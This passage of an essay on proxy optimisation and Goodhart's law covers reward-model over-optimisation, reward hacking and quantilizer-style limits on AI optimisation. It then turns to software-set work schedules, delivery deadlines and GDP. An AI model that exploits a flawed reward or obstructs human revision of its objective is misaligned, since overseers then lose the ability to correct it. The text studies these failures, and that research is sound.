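which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute *i*. In the workplace it is one divided by the amount already there, so speed has a sensitivity of 1/2, rest 1/4 and low cost 1/6. A proxy with room for two attributes should list speed and rest, and the robot will pay for them by letting costs rise. Such a proxy guarantees improvement only near the current state, so the human has to revise it before the robot has gone too far. The robot must therefore change the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and must not obstruct the revisions.

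Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. If each round's proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant, the process converges to the best feasible state, provided the utility and cost functions are suitably curved. In the workplace, that means trading low cost for speed while keeping the amount of rest constant.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objects that working out the sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The objection is a good one, but it does not rule out a rougher version of the remedy. A manager who cannot measure rest may still see that the staff are exhausted and need sleep more than another gain in speed.

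### Neth's criticism of the theorem

Neth accepts that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their floors but rejects compactness as the explanation of why that is bad. In his example, a world has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20, neither can fall below zero, and true utility is *x* + *y*. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with no beauty and a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if both attributes started at 3, for a utility of 6, but a gain if both started at 2, for a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so in one way it is too weak a condition to explain the harm. The theorem guarantees disaster only where floors are low enough, and floors in the real world might not be that low.

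It is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and a bad proxy can do damage under those functions too. In the square-root workplace, for example, ignoring rest makes things worse but never catastrophic.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. A robot that settles with all the omitted attributes at their floors has then missed the best outcome, though it may still have improved on the starting point. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now and every feasible state that puts that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. In that case, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

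The square-root workplace passes the Actual Balance test if it starts from an even split, because the even split is worth 6 and no division without rest is worth more than 4.90. But if the staff begin with eleven units of rest and half a unit each of speed and low cost, that division is worth only 4.73. The workplace then fails the test, because a robot that abolished rest would leave the staff slightly better off.

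Actual Balance also has the advantage of requiring only a ranking of states from better to worse, which even people who doubt that wellbeing has a numerical scale can accept. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. That seems right for a family that sleeps reasonably well and eats together reasonably often. It is less convincing for people whom the present arrangement serves badly, because they may have less to lose from an incomplete objective.

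Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the loss from developing a better objective. The square-root workplace loses 1.1 points by ignoring rest, so measuring rest and including it is worthwhile if the workplace would lose less than that to surveys and record-keeping. If it would lose more, the crude objective is the better choice.

All these results describe where optimisation ends up, but they do not show how soon problems begin. They also cover only objectives that leave something out, whereas an objective might include everything and weight it wrongly.

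### How small an error can be catastrophic

In 2009 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described human value as fragile, meaning that optimising a slightly altered version of it could produce a worthless world. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into theorems. In their scenario, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. Any value function that passes the test is a proxy.

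In this model, an optimiser shifts probability towards states the agent values highly, and shifts more as its power grows. A proxy is *catastrophic* if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as power increases, for every such optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance. It is *η-catastrophic* if the expected value ends at or below some level *η*. These definitions are demanding, since a proxy that does harm under some optimisers and good under others does not meet them.

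The simplest theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, *N*, each with a value between 0 and 1. The test allows the agent to disagree with humans on at most a fraction *β* of the states. If humans rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the test allows even one mistake (*β* ≥ 1/*N*). The proof sets the agent's value for the worst state to 1.

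Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn, and if both turn they crash.

| State of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

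The agent is right about three of the four states. Cross and colleagues describe one optimiser that multiplies the probability of each state by e^(*k* × the agent's value), where *k* is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If all four states start out equally likely, the probability of a crash is 25 per cent and the expected human value is 0.5. At *k* = 10, the probability of a crash is about 70 per cent and the expected human value is 0.26. At *k* = 100, a crash is almost certain. Larger junctions are harder to test, because twenty switches have more than a million settings and a single error among them could be fatal.

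Catastrophic proxies are easier to rule out when people rate more states as perfect. If humans rate *m* states as perfect and use at least three different values in all, a catastrophic proxy must disagree with them on at least *m* + 1 states. If 250 timetables out of 1,000 were perfect, a test that allowed 25 per cent disagreement would still exclude every wholly catastrophic proxy, although proxies with milder failures could pass.

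Cross and colleagues prove that no such test is strict enough when the world varies continuously and the test samples states from a smooth distribution. One can always add a spike to the true value function at the worst state, thin enough for the test to miss.

Their remaining theorem covers objectives that include every attribute but trade them off differently from humans. Within a bounded set of feasible states, such an objective can be *η*-catastrophic exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, has a human value of *η* or less. They describe a restaurant agent whose objective rises with both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Some such objectives still lead it to give up satisfaction entirely for more meals. In the twelve-unit workplace, adding a wellbeing term does little good if its weight is mistakenly set too low.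 If the objective gives rest one-hundredth of the weight of speed or low cost, the division that maximises it leaves rest about 0.06 units, and true utility falls from 4.16 to 0.76.

These theorems prove that harmful proxies exist but don't show how common they are, so they could be rare. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked function in their proof as not particularly natural, and expect that under a strong test the most natural proxies will be well aligned with humanity. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so this preference doesn't settle which ones training will produce. By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds a high probability of catastrophe in a model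 where an agent selects among a great many possible outcomes. The disagreement is about how errors are distributed, which is partly an empirical question.

### Varieties of Goodhart's law and experiments with reward models

Goodhart's law applies in fields from evolution to government, as *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024) argues, and it covers several different failures. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which a city's efforts to quieten its streets can illustrate:

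- *Regressional*: the proxy contains random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The quietest street on one night's readings is probably noisier than it looked.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Fewer cars mean better sleep, until there are so few that ambulances and night buses have gone too.
- *Causal*: the proxy goes along with the target without causing it. Earplugs sell well on noisy streets, but banning them would not make a street quieter.
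- *Adversarial*: other people have reasons of their own to game the measure, like the routing company that buries its complaints form.

Neth suggests that the theorem on omitted attributes helps explain why correlations fail under strong optimisation. A proxy may track an omitted good for years while nobody optimises hard for the proxy, then stop once an optimiser starts to take resources from whatever the proxy leaves out.

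Researchers can see this happen in *reward models*, which developers use to train chat assistants. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 before training and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score, given for a feature that raises the reward without making the answer better. If the spurious scores are, for example, 0.2, 0.1 and 1, the rewards are 0.62, 0.40 and 0.64, so the third answer gets the highest reward although it is the least acceptable and was the least likely before training.

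Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/*λ*), where a smaller *λ* means harder optimisation. With the same reward model throughout, average acceptability rises from 0.74 before training to 0.85 at *λ* = 0.1, because the good answer displaces the mediocre one. It then falls to 0.78 at *λ* = 0.01 and to 0.40 at *λ* = 0.001, where the system gives the bad answer almost every time.

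Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established this pattern experimentally in a 2023 paper. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its rankings of answers, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. They measured optimisation by the *KL divergence*, a statistical measure of how far a system's answers have moved from those it gave before optimisation. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell.

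More recent experiments have asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the divergence allowed. Allowing much more divergence than log *M* brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. In their experiments a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square root of log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gains, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* did almost as well,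 at 99.0 per cent, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

That slow growth makes more data a less promising fix for a bad proxy. If gains were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by about 40 per cent. But the gold standard in these experiments is another model, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work. The experiments also cannot detect any aspect of wellbeing that the gold model leaves out.

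Over-optimisation also occurs outside the original set-up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, and in systems that only select among finished answers. It can begin before training has gone through the data once. Larger models may over-optimise somewhat less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion, but it also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more thoroughly.

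Common remedies have helped but have not solved the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating how uncertain a reward is, often by training several reward models and comparing them. But if nobody measured something, all of the models can miss it. Repeating the cycle of feedback and training, which resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, does not remove the failures either, according to research cited in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026).

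### Limiting the optimisation

If nobody can perfect the objective, another option is to optimise it less aggressively. Neth discusses a simple version of this, which he calls chill optimisation. People build the best proxy they can, optimise it until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and try a better proxy. They only need to judge whether life is improving or deteriorating, though even this can be hard because harms may arrive late or have some other cause. The system must also let people switch it off.

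The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more formal limit, the *quantilizer*, in 2016. An ordinary maximiser takes the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take, and ranks them by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q* (the top tenth if *q* = 0.1), in proportion to each action's original probability.

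No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution is the behaviour of experienced signallers at the railway junction, who send both trains straight 90 per cent of the time and cause a crash once in 10,000 times. An agent with the faulty values in the table ranks the crash first, so a maximiser would cause it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would cause it once in 1,000 times and otherwise send both trains straight, which is what people wanted. This result depends heavily on the base distribution. If all four settings were equally likely in it, a quantilizer that picked from the top half would crash the trains half the time.

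Developers more often limit the KL divergence, which is a looser control. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3, from its base distribution. Another system could raise the probability of a crash from one in 10,000 to 30 per cent with a divergence of only 2.15, if it concentrated its departures from normal behaviour on that one action. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed that limiting divergence does not solve the problem when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few of them are enormous.

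Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers because people might find them easier to correct than a maximiser after noticing a mistake. But a quantilizer performs worse in some ways. If only one plan in 10,000 is brilliant, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it, so it misses most of the rare large gains along with the rare disasters.

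A quantilizer also offers little protection against harms that are already common. Suppose three in ten of the rosters human managers write leave staff short of sleep, and those rosters are also the cheapest. A quantilizer that picks from the cheapest tenth could choose one of them every time, even though it only picks the kinds of rosters managers already write. To prevent that, somebody would still have to include sleep in the objective or rule those rosters out.

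## Work schedules and delivery deadlines set by software

Software now draws up rosters for shops and restaurants, and sets deadlines for delivery riders and quotas for warehouse workers. It is usually designed to minimise labour cost or maximise output per hour, measures that leave out sleep, family plans and most accidents. Sometimes the omission hurts the employer too, because staff with erratic hours arrive late, quit or sell less. The metric is then a mistake that the employer has every reason to correct. Other metrics benefit the employer but harm workers or bystanders. Correcting those requires customers or shareholders to give something up, so somebody has to decide whether the workers' loss is larger.

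### From a sales forecast to a roster

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a retailer's software builds a roster. The finance department forecasts a store's sales or customer numbers from those in the same week of the previous year, adjusted for business trends and the weather. A formula converts the forecast into hours of labour. The software then gives hours to full-time staff and divides the rest among part-timers according to their stated availability. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the store needs, so the software gives many people a few hours each. Most of the algorithms come from research on scheduling factory machines, which, unlike workers, are not harmed by idle time.

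In an invented example, a shop needs two people from 10:00 to 12:00, five from 12:00 to 2:00, two from 2:00 to 5:00 and five from 5:00 to 7:00, a total of 30 hours of work. Two people can cover the whole day, and the shop needs three more only at the peaks. If those three stay from noon until seven, the shop pays for 39 hours. A program that minimises payroll will give them split shifts, with three unpaid hours in the middle, or call in six people for two hours each. A split shift takes up seven hours of a worker's day and she is paid for four. At a wage of $15 an hour, using split shifts for all three workers saves the shop $135 a day.

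Employers give short notice of schedules for a similar reason. A forecast for tomorrow is more accurate than one for next month, so an employer who posts the roster late, or keeps people on call, pays for fewer idle hours. The uncertainty shifts to staff, who keep time free that they may never be paid for. *Losing sleep over work scheduling* calls these practices "just-in-time" scheduling. Williams and colleagues cite a 2016 US survey in which 80 per cent of hourly workers said their hours varied from week to week, and 40 per cent knew their schedule a week or less in advance.

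Customers cause less of the variation in work schedules than retailers tend to assume. At the clothing chain Gap, changes in the number of shoppers explained only 30 per cent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed promotions and deliveries at the last minute. Some of this disruption benefited nobody. One manager expected 250 boxes and received 11, and another used 70 hours of staff time preparing for an executive visit that never took place.

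### The trial at Gap

Williams and her colleagues ran a randomised trial in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Nineteen stores tried to make schedules more stable, and nine served as controls. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random, and the other three, which had piloted the changes, stayed in the treatment group. Shortly before the trial, Gap had ended on-call shifts and begun posting schedules two weeks ahead in all its US stores, so the control stores had those improvements too. The trial tested five further changes.

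Managers in the treatment stores set standard start and finish times and tried to give each person the same shifts every week. They offered some part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through an app, and 13 stores received extra staff at times when an analysis showed they were losing sales. Gap's software kept producing schedules as before, and managers overrode it.

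Schedules became only a little steadier. In weeks with the changes, 41 per cent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the posted time, compared with 46 per cent in other weeks. Part-timers did not get more hours on average, although about half wanted them.

Even so, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the stores' sales rose by 3.3 per cent while labour fell by 1.8 per cent, which together raised productivity by 5.1 per cent. This peer-reviewed sales estimate is lower than the one in the 2018 report, which put the rise in median sales at 7 per cent, worth $2.9 million over 35 weeks. Even about half that amount would be far more than the $31,200 that Gap spent on extra staffing. The return on the investment is uncertain, though, because the sales figures measure revenue rather than profit and the researchers had no good figures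 for the time managers spent on the changes.

Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the labour savings to greater effort and less lateness. Managers told the researchers that people with regular start times could catch the same bus every day. Overall turnover did not change, but fewer experienced workers quit, and experienced workers presumably sell more. The trial cannot separate the effect of steadier hours from that of extra staff at busy times, but total labour fell, so the additional sales were not simply the result of a bigger payroll.

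The effects on wellbeing were smaller than one might expect from the business results. Before the changes, staff slept an average of 6.2 hours on nights when they worked and 7.9 hours on days off. *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) found that self-rated sleep quality improved by 6 to 8 per cent (about 0.2 points on a four-point scale). The evidence on stress, headaches and money problems was mixed, and there was no clear change in conflict between work and family. Only 48 per cent of eligible workers answered the surveys. A large effect would have been surprising after such a small change in schedules, and better sleep is the benefit one would expect first.

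At Gap, payroll hours were a poor proxy for the company's own profit. Marshall Fisher, a professor at the Wharton business school, has pointed out that a retailer can easily measure its weekly payroll, but not how much its staff add to revenue. Mintzberg argued that costs in general are easier to measure than benefits. When a Gap manager exceeded the store's allotted hours, an email to the whole district highlighted it in red, but the email did not count customers who left because nobody could find their size.

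### Laws on notice and rest

Employers who know of the Gap results may still not fix unstable schedules voluntarily, because such schedules do not always lose money. Several American cities and the state of Oregon have laws requiring more predictable schedules. Seattle's law, in force since 2017, covers hourly workers at retail and food companies with at least 500 employees worldwide. Employers must give two weeks' notice of schedules and pay extra if they make later changes or give a worker less than ten hours off between shifts.

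The extra pay requirement lets employers change shifts but makes each change cost them money. Suppose a manager could save $60 in wages by cancelling a four-hour shift the night before, but must pay the worker half of the lost wages. She still saves $30, so she will cancel if she expects a quiet enough day, and the worker gets $30. The rule also makes schedule changes add to payroll costs, which scheduling software already minimises.

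Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, evaluated the law through surveys that they advertised on Facebook and Instagram. They compared 754 workers in Seattle before the law, and further samples in the two years after it, with workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. Their estimate of the law's effect is

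(Seattle after − Seattle before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

The share of workers who had last-minute schedule changes without extra pay fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and 6 elsewhere, so the estimated effect is a 13-point fall. The same method gives an 11-point rise in the share with two weeks' notice of their schedules. The share with good or very good sleep rose by 11 points and happiness rose by 7, while the share with at least one material hardship, such as going hungry or struggling with bills, fell by 10. Psychological distress did not change.

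These are large effects for a law that many employers at least partly ignored. After two years, over 40 per cent of covered workers still had less than two weeks' notice. The surveys relied on self-reports from volunteers, and lacked data from earlier years to show whether trends in Seattle already differed from those elsewhere. Effects on schedules were somewhat smaller in a comparison with workers just outside the city, perhaps because employers there had changed their practices too.

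Harknett and colleagues also estimate that removing all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31 to 80 per cent. This is hard to believe because it extrapolates far beyond what happened in Seattle, where the law removed, on average, only half of one kind.

*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) evaluates laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia, using surveys of more than 87,000 hourly workers between 2017 and 2023. On average, the laws raised the share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules by 13 percentage points, from 45 per cent. They reduced "clopening", in which someone closes a shop at night and opens it the next morning, by 8 points, but had no detectable effect on cancelled or on-call shifts. New York's law raised advance notice by 25 points and Philadelphia's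 by about 5. Schneider and colleagues suspect that New York's large and well-publicised penalties explain part of the difference.

### The employers' case

Employers object that someone has to pay for stable schedules. A restaurant cannot know two weeks ahead whether it will rain or who will fall ill, so it must either schedule people it may not need or pay a premium to adjust. Some workers also want flexibility. At Gap, 62 per cent of part-timers in stores with a shift-swapping app used it to give away or pick up a shift. If a law made it expensive to add shifts at short notice, a student who wanted more hours might get fewer.

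Schneider and colleagues found no sign that employers cut wages or benefits in response to the laws. Their central estimate for working hours is a loss of 0.37 hours a week, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.8 hours to a gain of one. Losing 1.8 hours would reduce a typical worker's pay by about 5 per cent, which might matter more to her than knowing her shifts sooner.

Schneider and colleagues surveyed only people with jobs, so they could not measure employment. Other research they review found no overall effect on employment in New York or Oregon. Aaron Yelowitz's study of four laws found more involuntary part-time work, though Schneider and colleagues point out that it could not identify covered workers precisely.

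Such laws may also raise prices, an effect these evaluations did not measure. If wages took 15 per cent of a shop's revenue and a law added 2 per cent to payroll (invented figures), a price rise of 0.3 per cent would cover the expense. Shoppers would hardly notice that, but the total across every grocery bill in a city could be large.

The productivity gain at Gap might in principle pay for all of this, but Gap's managers volunteered for the trial and had researchers to help them, whereas a law also applies to employers who comply reluctantly. Experienced staff stayed longer at Gap, but Schneider and colleagues found that workers' average tenure fell slightly under the laws. Gap itself cut its notice period from two weeks to ten days when the trial ended.

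### Delivery times that shorten themselves

Delivery platforms control the pace of work by giving each order a deadline. A platform can use its records of similar deliveries to predict how long an order will take, then set that prediction as the limit. Riders who fear a penalty hurry, and the platform adds their faster times to its records.

Suppose riders aim to finish 10 per cent inside the limit, and the platform makes their average time the next limit. A limit of 40 minutes becomes 36, then 32.4, then 29.2, although nobody has found a shorter road. The riders' caution about being late is enough to push the limit down until they start to fail or take risks. An allowance of one-ninth on top of the average would hold the limit at 40 minutes. (The model is a simplification, and real platforms take account of much more.)

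Reporting from China suggests that delivery time limits can fall sharply. The magazine Renwu published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System" on 8 September 2020, after six months of research, and Chuang (2020) translated it into English. In another English version, on the website of the journalism prize True Story Award, a former supervisor for the platform Meituan recalls that the limit for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. A limit has to cover waiting at the restaurant and climbing stairs as well as riding. If waiting and climbing took 20 minutes, the time left for riding fell from 40 minutes to 18. Riders also often carry several orders at once.

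Part of the increase in speed was a real improvement. Zhang describes a rider who at first needed ten hours to deliver 18 orders and a month later could deliver as many in under four. But when practised riders' times set the standard, new riders have to meet it before they have learned the shortcuts.

Riders were under heavy pressure to meet the limits. Beijing Review reported that they faced penalties for meals that arrived even one second late, and that their punctuality rankings affected how much work they received. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Renwu that shrinking limits encouraged speeding and running red lights, according to Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020). Shanghai police recorded 325 road accidents involving food and parcel couriers in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and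 324 injuries. Two years earlier, as Yao recalls in *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons*, they had reported one death or injury every two and a half days, or only about 70 in six months. The number of deliveries also grew quickly, and the two counts may not cover the same couriers, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from shorter limits.

Within days of the Renwu article, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway, and its rival Ele.me announced a button for customers willing to wait another five or ten minutes. One sceptic quoted by Sixth Tone predicted that riders would use the extra minutes to take more orders, which is plausible because they are paid per order.

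Chinese regulators went further in July 2021, telling platforms to stop assessing riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to set moderate targets for punctuality and the number of orders. This addresses the feedback between speed and deadlines, much as the allowance does in the example. Rules in force since March 2022 require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when algorithms assign their orders. Meituan has since tested a system that logs riders off after twelve hours, and said it would phase out fines for lateness by the end of 2025. These measures reduce the penalties for riders more than they slow deliveries. Zhang puts the average delivery time at under 30 minutes, compared with an hour in 2016.

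### Warehouse quotas

A warehouse quota is the number of items a worker must pick, pack or stow in an hour, and handheld scanners can check progress continuously. Managers can fix the number in advance or set it relative to other workers' speed, for example by warning the slowest 5 per cent. Under a relative quota, the pressure to speed up never ends, because the slowest 5 per cent still get warnings even if everyone works 10 per cent faster.

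California passed the first state law on warehouse quotas in 2021, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed. Under California's law, large employers must give workers a written description of any quota. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers can ask for records of their own speed, but the law sets no maximum pace. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give proper notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and denied that it uses fixed quotas.

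There is some evidence that a faster pace causes injuries. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described an internal Amazon study that linked speed to injury. Amazon rejected the report and said it had later found the study's analysis flawed. The gap between Amazon and its industry could also reflect different goods, equipment or reporting habits, and it does not show whether the new laws have made anyone safer.

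### When the owner's metric works

One way to tell whether a metric is mistaken or shifts harm onto others is to ask what the company would do if it knew all of the metric's effects. A retailer that saw how many sales it was losing to unstable schedules would want steadier ones. A delivery platform might learn exactly how many riders its deadlines injure and still keep them, because customers like fast delivery and the injured riders bear most of the harm. A platform that slowed down alone could also lose orders to its rivals, so even a sympathetic manager might need a rule that applies to every platform.

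Many employers are in both situations at once. Injuries raise a warehouse's insurance and recruitment costs, so the employer bears part of the harm. The shop with the split shifts may lose some good staff because of them and still keep most of its gain of $135 a day. Employers acting for profit will correct a metric only as long as each further change pays for itself.

Beyond that point the gains and losses fall on different people. In an invented example, a shorter limit brings ten million meals seven minutes sooner, and customers would pay half a yuan per meal for this, or five million yuan in all. If the extra haste injures 50 people at a cost of 80,000 yuan each, the loss is four million yuan and the shorter limit narrowly passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. One death would reverse that result on almost any valuation of a life, but the platform's delivery times would be the same.

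Ele.me's button let customers weigh delivery speed against safety, but they get the meal sooner without facing the risks of riding. A law leaves the decision to legislators, who can hear from both sides but know less about the work. Riders know the risks best, but they may accept dangerous ones if they need the money, and pedestrians have no say in that choice.

Platforms may also be able to change what their software measures. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* suggests a measure of income stability for gig workers, which a platform could use to spread swings in demand more evenly between people and over time. This would address a real hardship, but a platform could improve its score by reducing what workers earn in their best weeks, so the measure would also need to include a minimum for average pay.

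## GDP as a measure of welfare, and the attempts to replace it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. Governments watch it partly because it is easy to count, which is also part of why Gap's head office watched payroll hours. Economists developed GDP's forerunner during the Great Depression to measure output. The man who led the work warned against treating it as a measure of welfare, but governments came to use it as one. Economists who want to replace GDP disagree about whether to use one better number or many.

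### What GDP adds up

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

GDP counts only final goods. The price of a loaf already includes the flour, so adding the baker's flour would count it twice. Market prices make it possible to add haircuts to bus rides, but they leave out most of what people do for each other without payment. If two mothers each look after their own child at home, their work is not counted in GDP. If they instead pay each other $300 a week to look after each other's child, GDP rises by about $31,000 a year, although the children get the same amount of care. A Boston timetable that forced thousands of families to buy after-school care could have raised GDP for the same reason.

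GDP also leaves out leisure. A country whose workers become more productive can have more goods or more free time, and only the goods raise GDP. In *Economic possibilities for our grandchildren reloaded*, Sarracino and Slater (2025) recall that John Maynard Keynes expected rising productivity to bring a 15-hour working week. Output has grown largely as he predicted, but working hours have not fallen that far in any industrial economy.

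GDP also does not subtract what production uses up. When a country fells a forest, its GDP includes the timber, with no deduction for the lost trees. GDP also includes spending that only protects people from damage, such as air filters bought because of pollution or alarms bought because of crime. Sarracino and Slater call this defensive consumption and argue that it leads to more of the same, because people work longer to pay for it and have less time for each other. It is uncertain how much growth this explains, since it is hard to tell whether someone pays for a film subscription because she is lonely or because she likes films.

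GDP per person is an average, so it doesn't show who gets the income. If one person in ten gains $20,000 and the other nine lose $1,000 each, the average rises by $1,100.

### Kuznets's warning

In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette had the US Senate order a report on national income. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), he believed that more federal spending would help end the Depression, and deciding where to spend it required better information about the economy. The economist Simon Kuznets took charge of the work. The US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) credits him with the final estimates and the text.

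Kuznets warned Congress that a country's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above", as quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026). Shorter versions often drop "as defined above", which matters because Kuznets was criticising a particular definition. His list of what that definition omitted began with unpaid work in the family. In another passage, quoted in Prime Economics' *Origins of National Income*, he objects to inferring from a 30 per cent fall in national income that welfare has fallen by 30 per cent.

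He seems to have thought a better definition was possible. *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia of the Social Sciences* (Columbia University Press) explains that he wanted figures for the distribution of income alongside the total, because only the two together could support conclusions about a country's welfare. In 1937 he described estimates that would subtract all spending on armaments.

The Second World War made that proposal unattractive. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle, who explains that the US government needed to know how much the economy could produce in total. Under the older definitions, a switch from consumer goods to weapons would have looked like a decline. After the war, countries that wanted American aid under the Marshall Plan had to report their gross national product, a close relative of GDP, using a 1947 United Nations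 standard, according to the Australian policy site The Point.

Economists also needed these figures, rather than a measure of happiness, to apply Keynes's theory of public spending. He argued that an extra pound of public spending raises output by more than a pound, because the people who receive it spend part of it again. In an example from Prime Economics, GDP has fallen by £100 billion and each pound of public spending adds £2.50 to output, so the government needs to spend £40 billion to make up the loss.

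Measuring output therefore made sense for managing slumps and wars, but governments gradually began using it to measure welfare too, which Kuznets had warned against. Moss recalls in the *Introduction* to the proceedings of a conference on the subject that by 1969 critics were attacking gross national product both as a national goal and as a measure.

### The case for GDP

GDP figures appear every quarter, and countries calculate them by shared rules. Few alternatives are published as promptly. In the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), an independent expert group recommends 31 other indicators but acknowledges that data for several of them arrive two to four years late, which is too late to guide a finance minister's response to a recession.

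Output also pays for things that improve lives. The expert group credits growth with indirectly helping to lengthen lives, reduce infant mortality and raise educational attainment. Both sides of the dispute described below accept that people in richer countries report higher life satisfaction on average. A country's GDP per person is a fair predictor of its life expectancy and average life satisfaction.

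That guess can still be wrong about changes within a single country. In Northern America, GDP per person grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy, the number of years people can expect to live in good health, stagnated from the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic. The expert group sees a similar risk with artificial intelligence, which could speed up productivity growth while causing mass unemployment and spreading new weapons, so GDP alone would be a poor way to judge the result.

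### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin described a puzzle now called the Easterlin paradox. At any one time richer countries are happier than poorer ones, but over the long run countries that grow faster do not seem to gain more happiness. One explanation is that people judge their incomes against other people's, so a pay rise that everybody receives pleases them less than one that only they receive. People also get used to what they have.

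O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, sets out how to test the claim. Researchers estimate two trends for each country over at least ten years, the average growth rate of GDP per person and the average yearly change in happiness, usually measured as life satisfaction. They then fit a line through the countries:

yearly change in happiness = *a* + *b* × growth rate.

The paradox holds if *b* is too small to matter. In 2022 Easterlin and O'Connor estimated *b* from two datasets covering up to 123 countries. Even at their largest estimate, about 0.01, a country would have to grow one percentage point faster every year for about a century to gain one point of happiness.

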